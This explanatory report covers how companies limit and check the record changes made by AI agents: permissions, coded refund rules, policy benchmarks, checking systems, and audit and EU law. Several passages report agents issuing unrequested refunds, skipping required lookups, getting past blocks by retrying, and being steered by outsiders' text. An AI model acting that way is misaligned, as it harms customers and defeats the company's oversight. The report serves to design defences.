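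Coworker also separates reading from writing. For each data source, an administrator can let staff ask questions about records without letting them change any. One switch covers both creating and updating, so a company that wants to allow updates but no new records has to rely on users' own permissions. Coworker doesn't check those permissions until the user confirms the change. If she lacks permission, the change fails and the record is safe, but she has wasted time reviewing it.

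The same separation matters for agents that get their actions from an outside tool server, a program that offers a set of tools. Microsoft advises turning off the "Allow all" setting for these connections and enabling only the tools the agent needs. A server that looks up suppliers' addresses may also have a tool for editing them, and "Allow all" would enable both.

### What narrow actions cost

If each action is narrow, the agent may need many of them. Suppose the retailer's staff and customers ask for changes to six fields on an order and about six on each of nine other types of record. One general action could make all of those changes, but with a separate action for each field, the retailer would need about 60. Each would need its own description, code and tests, and someone would have to repair them whenever the order system changed. A long list also makes it harder for the model to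 choose an action, as Gillespie and Perry found.

Surapani and colleagues point out that people value agents for their flexibility, which tempts developers to give agents a broad set of tools and credentials at the start. A broad action also makes a better demonstration because it can handle requests nobody planned for.

The retailer can group fields that customers change together and that would do similar harm if they were wrong, instead of creating one action per field. The delivery date, the time slot and the note to the driver could share an action. The delivery address should probably have its own, because a wrong address can send the goods to a stranger, and the retailer may want stricter checks on it. Actions that read records can be more general than actions that change them, provided that the fields are well chosen and the code checks whose records they are.

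A general update action is easier to justify in an agent for staff. An employee using Coworker could make the same edits by hand, the assistant has no more permission than she does, and she has to confirm each change. None of this is true of an agent that serves the public under its own account. The retailer should spend its development budget first on the public agent's actions that move money or goods.

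Some narrow actions aren't worth building. If customers ask only twice a month to change the name on an invoice, staff can do it.

### What permissions can't express

Surapani and colleagues examined how the permission systems of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms apply to agents. These systems can identify the software making a call and restrict the kinds of tool it may use, but they don't take into account the task that is supposed to justify the call.

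For example, a customer asks where her parcel is, and the agent mistakes her irritation for a complaint and refunds £20. The agent has permission to issue refunds, the order is hers and the amount is under the cap, so every check passes. The refund is wrong only because she never asked for one, and permission settings can't check for that.

Permissions also apply to each call separately, so they can allow a harmful combination of calls. An agent may need to read confidential price agreements for one job and email customers for another, but it shouldn't email a customer what it has just read. Microsoft gives the example of an invoice agent that sends financial records outside the company through steps that are each legitimate on their own. It therefore recommends "least agency" as well as least privilege, which means also limiting how much an agent may do without asking, for instance by requiring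 approval for high-impact actions.

When an agent uses its own account, the order system may identify only that account and not the customer or employee the agent is acting for. Permissions can also outlast the task they were granted for. If an administrator lets an agent merge duplicate customer records for one morning's clean-up, the agent keeps that permission until somebody removes it.

Newer standards allow a single grant of permission to include details such as a payee and an amount. Translating an instruction like "sort out these returns" into such details is difficult because a person or a system must decide which returns it covers and what sorting them out includes. Surapani and colleagues found no widely adopted way to specify a task so that the system holding the records can enforce it.

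The retailer can approximate one for refunds. Its refund action could require the number of an open return case, and the code could check that the case covers the order and close the case once the refund is paid. The customer who only asked about her parcel has no open case, so the £20 refund fails. This works only if the customer or a member of staff opens the case, because an agent that can open cases could open one for her and then make the refund.

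## Checking each proposed action against business rules

A retailer that permits an agent to issue refunds still needs to check each refund the agent proposes. Whether a refund should go through depends on facts about the order, such as when the item arrived and how much of its price the retailer has already refunded. The retailer can write this check either as an instruction to the model or as code.

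Salesforce advises builders to use code for anything the company must enforce every time, including calculations and steps that have to happen in a set order, and to use instructions for matters like tone, formatting and how to ask for missing details. In its password-reset example, a script requires an identity check before any reset, while an instruction tells the agent to ask how the customer would like to verify their identity. If the model fails to follow the instruction, the service is slightly clumsy, but skipping the identity check could let a stranger take over the customer's account.

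Salesforce's sample refund action divides the work in the same way. The model determines that the customer wants a refund and calls the action, and code inside the action applies a 30-day limit. As printed, that code counts the days backwards and takes the order date from the model. Both faults are easy to fix by counting from the order date to today and reading that date from the order itself.

As the sample shows, coded rules can be wrong too. But the retailer can test the code with an order from last week and one from last year, and it will give the same results until someone changes it. If the rule is instead an instruction to the model, a test shows only what the model did that time.

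Agentforce Script, Salesforce's language for defining an agent, combines instructions and fixed steps in one text file. In Salesforce's guide, a customer's administrator recalls having "paragraphs of repetitive instructions everywhere to try and force behaviour" before replacing them with conditions in a script. This is a vendor's testimonial, but it is believable that administrators repeat instructions this way.

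A script, like an instruction, covers only its own agent. A rule that must also apply to outside assistants should therefore be in the refund action's code or, better, in the order system.

### How reliably agents follow written policy

The best-known tests of whether agents follow business rules are τ-bench and its successor, τ²-bench. In each task, an agent talks to a simulated customer, must follow a written company policy and can change records in a test database. Some tasks require a change, while in others the policy forbids what the customer wants. To pass, the agent must leave the database in the right state and give the customer the information she needs.

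A business rule has to hold every time, so success in every run of a task matters more than the average success rate. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed correctly in every run, with the policy in their instructions and no other checks. The three-run figures come from *Think Before You Act* (2026), and the four-run figures come from *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026).

| Model | Runs per task | Airline (50 tasks) | Telecom (114 tasks) |
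|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | Not tested | 75% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3 | 74% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 72% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 | 68% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 72% | Not tested |
| GPT 5.4 | 4 | 46% | 19% |

Claude Opus 5.5 solved 113 of the 114 telecom tasks at least once, but only 85 in all three runs. It can evidently do nearly all the tasks, but not consistently. On τ²-bench's retail tasks, which are closest to the work of a retailer's agent, GPT 5.4 succeeded in 80 percent of its runs but completed only 60 percent of the tasks correctly in all four runs.

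Many of these failures would not harm a record. In the telecom tasks, for example, agents often give up on a technical problem too early. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) estimates that policy violations cause about a quarter of failures on the airline tasks.

Tasks in which the agent should refuse measure violations more directly. GPT 5.4 failed 14 percent of its runs on these tasks in the airline set and 28 percent in the telecom set. Awkward requests are far more common in the tests than in a normal day's work, so a real company would probably see fewer violations per conversation.

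### The rule check as a function

A rule check takes four inputs and gives one of three results:

check(action, parameters, state, policy) → ALLOW, PROMPT or DENY

For the cracked kettle, the action is "issue refund", and the parameters are the order number, the amount and the reason. The state is what the order system holds at that moment, such as who placed the order, when it arrived, what it cost and what the retailer has already refunded. The policy is the current set of rules. The model supplies only the action and the parameters, and the check's code reads the state.

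ALLOW lets the action run. DENY stops it and returns the reason to the agent, so the agent can explain the refusal or correct a mistake. PROMPT holds the action until an authorised person decides. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) bases an entire system for running agents on the separation between the model, which only proposes actions, and the surrounding software, which authorises them.

The retailer might start with three rules for refunds:

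1. DENY if the order does not belong to the verified customer or arrived more than 30 days ago.
2. DENY if this refund and any earlier refunds on the order would together exceed what the customer paid for it.
3. PROMPT if this refund would take the customer's total refunds over the past 30 days above £100.

The £100 is only a placeholder, since choosing that threshold is a separate decision. When rules disagree, the strictest result applies. Here are four proposed refunds:

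| Proposed refund | What the order system shows | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £39 for a kettle | Arrived 6 days ago, cost £39, no earlier refunds | Pass | Pass | Pass | ALLOW |
| £390 for the same kettle | As above | Pass | DENY | PROMPT | DENY |
| £45 for a toaster | Arrived 41 days ago, cost £45, no earlier refunds | DENY | Pass | Pass | DENY |
| £30 for a lamp | Arrived 10 days ago, cost £30, £85 refunded this month on other orders | Pass | Pass | PROMPT | PROMPT |

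The £390 refund breaks two rules. Rule 3 alone would have sent it to a member of staff, who might have approved it in a hurry. But no one should approve a refund of ten times the price, so DENY is the better result. The lamp refund is probably legitimate, but the customer has had several refunds this month, so a person should look at it.

The retailer also has to decide what happens when the check can't be completed, for instance because the order system is down. For refunds, the result should be PROMPT or DENY, because with ALLOW none of the rules would be enforced during a fault.

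### Turning a policy document into checks

The retailer's three rules are short enough to write by hand, but many company policies run to dozens of pages. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, built a system called ToolGuard that uses language models to turn such documents into code. One of the policies in their tests lets passengers cancel a flight within 24 hours of booking, but after that requires insurance for economy tickets unless the airline itself cancelled. ToolGuard processes it like this:

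1. A model finds the passages that apply to the "cancel reservation" action and splits them into separate rules.
2. For each rule, it writes examples of requests that comply and requests that don't, such as cancelling an uninsured economy ticket 36 hours after booking.
3. A specialist can review the rules and examples.
4. A model turns the examples into tests, then writes and repairs the code until it passes them or runs out of attempts.
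5. A specialist can review the code, which then runs before every cancellation.

Each step can introduce errors. In the first step, GPT-4o did best overall but found only 77 percent of the relevant passages. Missing passages are worse than irrelevant ones because a specialist can easily delete a rule that doesn't belong but may not notice that one is missing. The reviewer in step 3 should have the original policy open alongside the list to catch these omissions.

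The code also contained errors. Zwerdling and colleagues wrote 61 tests by hand, and the best model's code passed an average of 82 percent of them when people had prepared the list of rules and 75 percent when a model had prepared it. These models are old and current ones would probably do better, but a company still shouldn't deploy such code without reading it. The method is already in a product. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* describes a component that generates ToolGuard code from plain-language rules. One of its settings reuses existing code, so a company can keep running the version its specialist reviewed.

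Some mistakes are harder to spot than a missing passage. *Think Before You Act* describes a telecom policy under which the agent should turn on roaming for customers who are travelling. A model translated this into a check that roaming was on "or the user is not traveling". The check could pass even if nobody had asked the customer whether she was travelling. The solution was a separate step in which the agent asks her.

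Translation errors seem to block legitimate actions more often than they allow forbidden ones. *Agenra* (2026), which introduces a language for writing authorisation rules, tested 67 small changes to a policy. Five allowed forbidden actions, 22 blocked legitimate ones and two did both. Errors that allow too much may still be more dangerous, because customers complain when the retailer refuses a valid refund but not when it pays one they weren't owed.

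### What a model can safely contribute

Code can read an order's price and delivery date directly, but it can't easily tell whether the customer asked for a refund or agreed to the amount, because that information is only in the conversation. Some systems search the conversation for set phrases, which *PolicyGuard* (2026), an earlier paper by Kang's team, criticises because customers phrase things in too many ways. For example, a keyword list that contains "yes" and "I agree" will miss "go on then".

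A language model is better at this, but it should supply facts and let code make the decision. In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a model can only choose from fixed answers to narrow questions, such as whether a value came from an untrusted source. Fixed rules then decide whether the action may run. *Think Before You Act* describes JevAct, a system that asks a small model yes-or-no questions. The model returns only probabilities, and JevAct counts an answer as "no" only when the probability of "yes" is 5 percent or less.

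For the retailer, a model could answer "Did the customer ask for a refund?", while code compares the refund amount with the price. A persuasive email can't make the code skip a rule. The model can still get a fact wrong, which makes the verdict wrong too, but staff can see which answer caused the error.

### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Several permitted actions can add up to a forbidden result. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. If it makes three $90 purchases in a day, each is within the first limit, but the $270 total exceeds the second. Checking each purchase separately misses the violation. A cap on single refunds would have the same gap, so the retailer's second and third rules use running totals.

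A check can also run too early. In another of their examples, an insurer must refer any customer with more than $250,000 of losses in the past five years to a manager. The first document shows $210,000, so the check passes and the case goes for an automatic quote. A second document then raises the total to $285,000, but the system doesn't repeat the check, and the insurer issues the quote without a manager seeing it. The check should run on the final figure, just before the company commits itself. The retailer's refund check should likewise come after the agent has added any return postage. The order system also has to lock the order from the check through the payment, or the agent could find no earlier refund in each of two simultaneous conversations and pay twice.

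The hardest case to spot is when the agents' own judgements change the figure that the rule uses. Suppose the insurer sends any application with three or more serious discrepancies to a senior colleague, and an agent finds four. One automated step corrects an address, another removes a duplicate claim, and a third classes a difference in floor area as too small to matter. Only one discrepancy remains, so the senior colleague never sees the application. Each step is reasonable, but together they make a decision that none of them was authorised to make. Kurady and colleagues recommend calculating such figures from the original evidence. The retailer could have the same problem if its agent can record a payment as a "goodwill credit" and rule 3 counts only refunds.

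An agent can also skip a required check and still reach the right result. Rabinovich and colleagues describe a customer who asks to cancel a flight and mentions she booked it this morning. The agent cancels it without looking up the booking time. She is telling the truth, so the database ends up correct and the test counts a success. Across six models, this kind of lucky success occurred in 8 to 17 percent of the runs that changed records. The check agents skipped most often was whether a new flight was available before moving a passenger onto it.

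Kang and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 also skipped required lookups. In airline tasks that it completed correctly, it made 25 percent of its changes without a lookup that the policy required, and in retail tasks, 48 percent. On a set of telecom tasks, it reached the right outcome in 79 of 160 runs, but followed the required procedure in only 28 of those. Skipping a lookup does harm only when the customer gives wrong information, such as a date they misremember or lie about.

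A coded rule solves most of this, because the code looks up the booking time whether or not the agent did. It helps less with steps that don't appear in a record, such as explaining a charge before the customer agrees to it. Those steps need a check that can read the conversation.

### How well four checking systems work

ActGov, ToolGuard, PolicyGuide and JevAct all check an agent's actions before they run. ActGov is mainly meant to stop outsiders' text from steering the agent, so its tests measure how often such attacks succeed. The other three help agents follow company policy. PolicyGuide, built by Kang and colleagues, turns the policy into a map of required steps. Before each of the agent's replies, a second model identifies the first missing step and gives the agent its next instruction.

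The ToolGuard figures below come from Kang and colleagues' tests, which used a more recent model than the original study did. "Wrongly handled" is the share of runs that failed on tasks where the policy forbade what the customer wanted.

| System | Test tasks | Models | Change in violations | Change in completed tasks | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActGov | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Qwen3.6-flash, MiniMax-M2.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-4o mini | Successful attacks: 3–7% to 0% on AgentDojo, 4–11% to under 1% on AgentDyn | Down 4–14 points on AgentDojo and 0–17 on AgentDyn | Not among its measures |
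| ToolGuard | τ²-bench airline | GPT 5.4 | Wrongly handled: 14% to 3% | 64% to 58% | Not timed |
| PolicyGuide | τ²-bench airline, retail and telecom | GPT 5.4 | Wrongly handled: 14% to 2% (airline), 7% to 4% (retail), 28% to 10% (telecom) | 64% to 78% (airline), 80% to 81% (retail), 38% to 87% (telecom) | Conversations took 5.5 to 5.8 times as long |
| JevAct | τ²-bench airline and telecom, plus BFCL, a test of tool use | Eleven; the averages here cover GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Not counted separately | 66% to 72% (airline), 53% to 76% (telecom) | Left for future work |

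ToolGuard prevented most violations but also blocked much legitimate work. On tasks where the agent should have made a change, GPT 5.4's success rate fell from 43 to 21 percent of runs. A company that tracked only violations would consider ToolGuard a success even if customers struggled to change their flights.

PolicyGuide reduced violations and completed more tasks, with by far the largest gain in telecom, where the policy consists largely of steps in a fixed order. On retail tasks, the overall improvement was too small to rule out chance. PolicyGuide also lengthened the average retail conversation, including the simulated customer's turns, from 35 seconds to 194. The extra model calls cost $0.34 to $0.56 per conversation, which is hard to justify for a question about a delivery date.

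Most of JevAct's benefit on airline tasks may come from ordinary code rather than its judging model, which costs less than a fifth of a cent per task. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, code checks alone raised the success rate from 50 to 68 percent, and adding the judge's questions raised it to 72 percent. Each figure comes from one run of 50 tasks, so the second increase is only two tasks. A control that sent every change back to the agent once, whether right or wrong, left the rate at 50 percent. For gpt-oss-120b, though, asking the agent to reconsider helped as much as the full system. The telecom gain also disappeared when a different model played the customer, so it may not carry over to real customers.

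Neither PolicyGuide nor JevAct enforces rules absolutely. After PolicyGuide blocks a change, an immediate retry can go through. Kang and colleagues forced such a retry in 13 test cases, and all 13 succeeded. PolicyGuide also lets the agent continue if the checking model fails. JevAct sends a proposed change back at most twice, then lets the next attempt run unchecked. These choices keep an agent from getting stuck, which is sensible in a system meant to improve the agent's performance, but they make either system unsuitable as the only check before a payment.

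The retailer should therefore put its refund limits in ordinary code that the agent can't bypass by retrying. It could add a small judging model to check facts that exist only in the conversation. A system like PolicyGuide makes more sense for long procedures, such as diagnosing a broken appliance, where the customer can tolerate some delay.

### Cases that the rules did not foresee

The main objection to coded rules is that nobody can write one for every case. Suppose the manufacturer recalls the toaster because it can catch fire. The retailer wants to refund everyone who bought it, but rule 1 rejects refunds for orders that arrived more than 30 days ago. A human clerk would see at once that the rule wasn't meant for recalls, but the code will keep rejecting those refunds until somebody changes it.

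ActGov's rules come from a model that studies sample tasks, and they can work very badly on other tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested rules made for one set of tasks on another. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 77 percent of the AgentDyn tasks with no checks and 60 percent with rules made for those tasks. With rules made for AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10 percent of the tasks.

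The usual answer is to send unforeseen cases to a person. The retailer could keep DENY for refunds that are never right, such as those larger than what the customer paid, and change the 30-day limit from DENY to PROMPT. The toaster refunds would then go to staff, who know about the recall. Refunds whose reason is "other" could go to staff as well. If the retailer makes 400 refunds a day and 3 percent fall outside the rules, staff have 12 to review. At 30 percent, they have 120 and will probably start approving them without much thought. The retailer can also use the held cases to improve its rules. For example, a dozen toaster refunds in one morning suggest that it should add a rule for recalls.

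This reply works only when the check can tell that a case is unusual. All three rules would probably allow the mistaken £20 refund to the customer who only asked where her parcel was. Such cases may be common. *Think Before You Act* examined 101 incorrect changes that agents had proposed during development, and 42 of them passed every check drawn from the policy. Those checks covered what the company permits, but the agents had proposed something the customer hadn't asked for.

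## What accounting rules and law require

Accounting rules and law limit the retailer's choice of checks, depending on where it lists its shares and whether its agents make decisions about people. There is far more official advice about agents than binding law, and very little of the law requires a person to approve a change before it happens.

### Internal control over financial reporting

A company's published accounts add up a large number of ordinary entries, such as sales, refunds and supplier invoices. Internal control over financial reporting is the set of controls meant to make those accounts reliable. One example is a rule against paying an invoice until it matches an order. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) explains that these controls should address arithmetic errors, misapplied accounting rules and fraud.

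Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 applies to companies with shares listed in the US. Its current text, the U.S. Code's *Management assessment of internal controls*, requires management to assess in each annual report whether these controls were effective at the end of the financial year. The company's outside auditor must then examine that assessment and report on it. Smaller listed companies don't need the auditor's report, and neither do "emerging growth companies", most of which listed recently.

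In *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, proposed exempting many more companies from the auditor's report. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the current draft, writes that about 81 percent of the domestic companies in the SEC's analysis could go without the report. Management at every listed company would still have to make its own assessment, according to Weaver's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings*. The plan was still a proposal in late October 2026.

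Section 404 applies equally whether a clerk or an agent makes an entry, and it doesn't prescribe particular controls. A related provision of the Securities Exchange Act requires controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". Management can therefore authorise a class of transactions in advance, such as refunds up to the purchase price within 30 days.

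### What the auditor tests

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of US-listed companies. Its standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, *AS 2201*, dates from 2007 and doesn't mention AI agents, but it covers the entries they make.

Suppose the retailer lists its shares in New York. The auditor starts from the accounts and looks for places where an error could be material (large enough to matter to investors). For each of these, the auditor usually follows a transaction from its origin to the accounts to see who or what starts, authorises and records it. The auditor then tests whether the important controls are well designed and work in practice.

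Many of an agent's changes will get little attention from auditors. If the retailer makes 400 refunds a day averaging £39, they total about £5.7 million a year. At a company with annual profits of £300 million, even frequent mistakes in those refunds probably wouldn't be material. Auditors don't have to test controls whose failure couldn't reasonably lead to a material misstatement. The standard exists to protect investors, so it does little for a customer who receives the wrong refund.

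Journal entries add to or correct the company's main ledger directly, and a single entry can change the accounts by millions. The auditor must evaluate how the company starts, authorises and records these entries when it closes its books. If an agent posts a year-end adjustment, the auditor will want to know who authorised it and what would have stopped an incorrect one.

Under AS 2201, the auditor has to test the retailer's control even after a year without errors, because an absence of misstatements doesn't prove that the control works. The strongest kind of test is to perform the control again and compare the results. This works well for a refund limit in code but is less conclusive for a model's judgement, which can vary from one run to the next. Under the standard, a control can still count as effective despite occasional deviations.

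A flaw in the controls can also count against the company before it causes any error. A "material weakness" is a gap in the controls that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement won't be prevented or detected. Suppose the retailer pays suppliers £200 million a year and its agent can change their bank details with no further check. If a payment goes to the wrong account, the books show the debt as settled although the retailer still owes it. The auditor could find a material weakness even if this has never happened, and would then have to issue an adverse opinion on the company's controls. A monthly comparison with suppliers' own statements might prevent that finding if it is precise enough to catch a material error in time.

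### Access, program changes and operations

A refund limit is only as reliable as the system it runs on. If anyone in the IT department can edit the limit, a successful test in June proves little about December. Auditors therefore also look at general IT controls, which cover access to programs, changes to programs and the running of the systems. Here is how each might apply to the retailer:

| General control | Ordinary finance software | An agent |
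|---|---|---|
| Access to programs | Who can post entries and who can edit the code | What the agent identity can do and who can edit the agent's instructions |
| Program changes | Testing and approval of new code | Testing and approval of changes to topics, instructions, actions and the model version |
| Computer operations | Whether overnight jobs finished | Whether scheduled runs finished and whether the agent posted anything twice after a fault |

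Good general controls can save the retailer money because AS 2201 lets the auditor rely on an earlier test of an entirely automated control after verifying that the control hasn't changed. A coded refund limit fits this description well, but an instruction to a model fits it poorly because the vendor can replace the model while the wording stays the same. Even code needs retesting when the data changes. The standard gives the example of a control designed for positive amounts that stops working once negative ones appear, much like the fault in Salesforce's sample refund code.

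Outside companies usually own the platform and the model. If a vendor's service is part of the retailer's accounting systems, the retailer's auditor also needs evidence about the vendor's controls. That evidence often comes from a report by the vendor's own auditor, whose conclusions may depend on customers having certain controls of their own. The retailer should check that it has those controls, because the vendor's report doesn't cover permissions that the retailer set itself.

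### COSO's advice on generative AI

Management and the auditor have to judge the controls against the same recognised framework. A widely used one comes from COSO, a private body sponsored by five accounting, auditing and finance associations. In February 2026, COSO published *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI*, which applies its framework to generative AI, including agents. This general guidance has no legal force, but a company that already uses the framework can expect its auditor to know the guidance.

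COSO's basic advice is to treat a model's output as a claim that needs evidence, with more human checking where the risk is greater. It doesn't ask for a person to approve every entry. In one of its examples, an agent reconciles accounts and posts an entry automatically if its confidence in the match is above a validated threshold and the entry triggers no policy exception. Everything else goes to a queue for human review. Changing the threshold requires approval from several people, followed by checks on a sample of the new postings.

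"Validated" matters because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong match. The retailer would have to compare past confidence scores with the correct matches before choosing a threshold, and again after a model update.

COSO also distinguishes between relying on AI and using it. If an agent matches journal entries to documents and a manager approves the postings after seeing only the agent's output, the company is relying on the AI, even though a person approved the postings. The company then needs the same standard of evidence as for any other financial control, including a record of the prompt, configuration and model version. If the manager redoes the matching for all or a sample of the entries, COSO allows proportionately less evidence about the AI.

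Approvers also can't catch an entry that the agent never proposes. COSO describes an accounting team whose AI process recorded expected expenses from past invoices. When a supplier moved from monthly to quarterly billing, the process missed the change and recorded no expense for the month. The team found the omission by comparing the month's figures with what it expected. It then added alerts for changes in billing patterns and had a senior accountant review the process at each monthly close.

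The PCAOB has moved more slowly. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025) reports that board member Christina Ho said in November 2025 that the PCAOB had fallen behind on technology and that audit firms needed clear guidance on AI. Its recent amendments on technology in audits don't specifically cover AI, according to CalCPA's *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit Part 1*. Nexairi's *What is the PCAOB's New Technology Research Project?* quotes a May 2026 notice of research into whether the growing use of technology by companies and auditors calls for action. Until the PCAOB acts on that research, auditors have to work out for themselves how AS 2201 applies to agents.

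Companies may also have more agents than they realise. The Center for Audit Quality (2026) warns that "invisible AI" inside finance software can affect how work reaches reviewers, even if nobody decided to introduce it.

### Do an agent and its user count as one party or two?

Segregation of duties is the rule that no single person or account may both start and approve a sensitive transaction. If one clerk can add a supplier and approve payments, she can invent a supplier and pay herself. If a second person has to approve the payment, the clerk must deceive that person or find an accomplice. The second person may also notice honest mistakes, such as a wrong amount.

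Neither AS 2201 nor COSO's guidance settles whether an agent and the employee who started it count as one party or two. The accounting software may well treat them as two. If a clerk's request runs under her account and the approval runs under the agent's, the system records two different names and the formal rule is met, even though the clerk may have directed both steps.

It is safer to ask which people control each step, as in these examples:

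| Arrangement | Who controls the request | Who controls the approval | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk asks the agent to prepare a payment, then confirms it herself | Clerk | Clerk | One |
| A clerk asks for a payment, and an agent that she can talk to approves it | Clerk | Partly the clerk, through what she tells it | One |
| A clerk asks for a payment, and a coded rule that she can't change allows it | Clerk | Whoever controls the rule | Two, within the limits of the rule |
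| A scheduled agent proposes a payment, and the manager who wrote its instructions approves it | Manager | Manager | One |
| An agent proposes a payment, and a manager with no control over the agent approves it | Whoever started or configured the agent | Manager | Two |

The second arrangement offers some protection against honest mistakes, because an agent can notice that an invoice doesn't match its order. It offers much less against fraud. A dishonest clerk would have to persuade a human colleague to risk his job, but she could try different explanations on an agent until one worked. Using two agents doesn't solve this if the same person configures both.

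The fourth arrangement is easy to overlook because no person requests each payment. To address it, COSO advises companies to separate the power to configure an AI system from the authority to review its output. COSO also warns that an agent that routes work can itself break the segregation rule, for instance by sending a payment for approval to the person who requested it.

A project on agent identity at the US standards agency NIST would examine how to trace an agent's action to the human who delegated the authority for it, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. If actions could be traced this way, the retailer's finance system could compare the people behind the two steps as well as the account names.

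A small company may not have enough staff to separate every duty. AS 2201 accepts this and tells auditors to evaluate the alternative controls the company uses. For example, an owner who reads every line of the bank statement each week could catch a payment to an invented supplier.

### Automated decisions about people

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are recruitment with no human involvement and the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

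Most of the changes the retailer's customer-service agent makes are too minor to fall under Article 22, because a new delivery date or a £39 refund is unlikely to affect anyone significantly. If the retailer sells on credit and an agent rejects a customer's application, Article 22 probably applies.

Article 22 has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person request human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. A company that qualifies for either of these two exceptions can therefore automate the decision and provide a human afterwards, on request, but if no exception applies, it needs real human involvement before the decision takes effect.

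European regulators' guidelines call for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers the relevant information, so adding a person who always agrees doesn't meet that requirement. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. An agent that only recommends rejecting applicants could likewise fall under Article 22 if staff nearly always follow its recommendation.

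The UK rule is looser. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with provisions that restrict automated decisions mainly where they use sensitive data, such as health records. For other significant decisions, companies must tell people about the decision, let them contest it, and let them get a human to intervene.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act can apply to companies outside the EU if they place AI on the EU market, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. Article 14, on human oversight, applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Makers must design these systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, override their output and stop them. Under Article 26, a company using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

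Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve individual actions in advance. The clearest exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. For most of these, at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A company that uses an agent to screen job applicants must oversee it effectively, but could do so by reviewing and correcting its decisions rather than approving each one beforehand.

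Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for. The Act's list includes several ordinary business uses:

- choosing job applicants, and deciding on promotion or dismissal
- allocating work on the basis of people's behaviour or traits, and monitoring their performance
- assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud
- assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance

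Refunds, orders, supplier records and journal entries aren't on the list. An agent that does a narrow procedural task in one of the listed areas may also fall outside the high-risk class if it doesn't profile people. Entering a pay rise that a manager has already decided on would probably count as such a task, but recommending who should get one probably wouldn't.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in the list, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so a company that automates recruitment or lending in the EU can't wait until 2027 to provide for human involvement.

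### What regulators advise

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US stockbrokers, gives some of the most specific advice for a single industry. In December 2025 it added a section on generative AI to its annual oversight report (FINRA, 2025). The section covers agents for the first time (Debevoise, *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report*, 2025). The risks it lists include agents that act without human approval, exceed their authority or are hard to audit (InvestmentNews, *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*).

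FINRA's 2026 oversight report creates no new rules, and DLA Piper (2025) reports that its points on agents are ones firms "may want to consider". But brokers' existing binding duties to supervise their business and keep records still apply when an agent does the work. DLA Piper reads the report as expecting at least some human oversight or adapted quality checks. GRC Report's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk* says that FINRA's 2026 examinations will look at how firms manage AI. Brokers would therefore be unwise to ignore this advice, although it does not apply directly to retailers.

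In January 2026, Singapore's government published a framework for AI agents, meant for any organisation, which CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes as a best-practice guide. It advises organisations to limit agents' autonomy and their access to tools and data, and to define "significant checkpoints at which human approval is required", according to the ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Each organisation has to decide which checkpoints are significant. The framework also warns that people may trust a system too much after it has worked well for a while, Fintech News Singapore reports. Checkpoints may therefore become less useful over time.

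NIST is at an earlier stage. Its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) is a draft concept paper that consists mostly of questions, such as how a company should identify its agents and which existing standards need to change. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). The project aims to produce a practical guide with working examples (Hogan Lovells, *Shaping the future of AI security*). That guide could help the retailer with technical choices, but it wouldn't specify which refunds need approval.

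### Changes that no specific rule covers

The table applies the binding rules to seven changes that the retailer's agents might make. It assumes that the retailer lists its shares in the US and has customers and staff in the EU.

| Change | US financial-control rules | GDPR Article 22 | EU high-risk rules, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a delivery date | Rarely relevant | No | No |
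| Refund a £39 kettle | Only if refunds as a whole could be material | Very unlikely | No |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Controls over payments | Very unlikely | No |
| Post a year-end journal entry | Controls over authorising and recording entries | No | No |
| Reject a customer's credit application | Rarely relevant | Yes | Yes |
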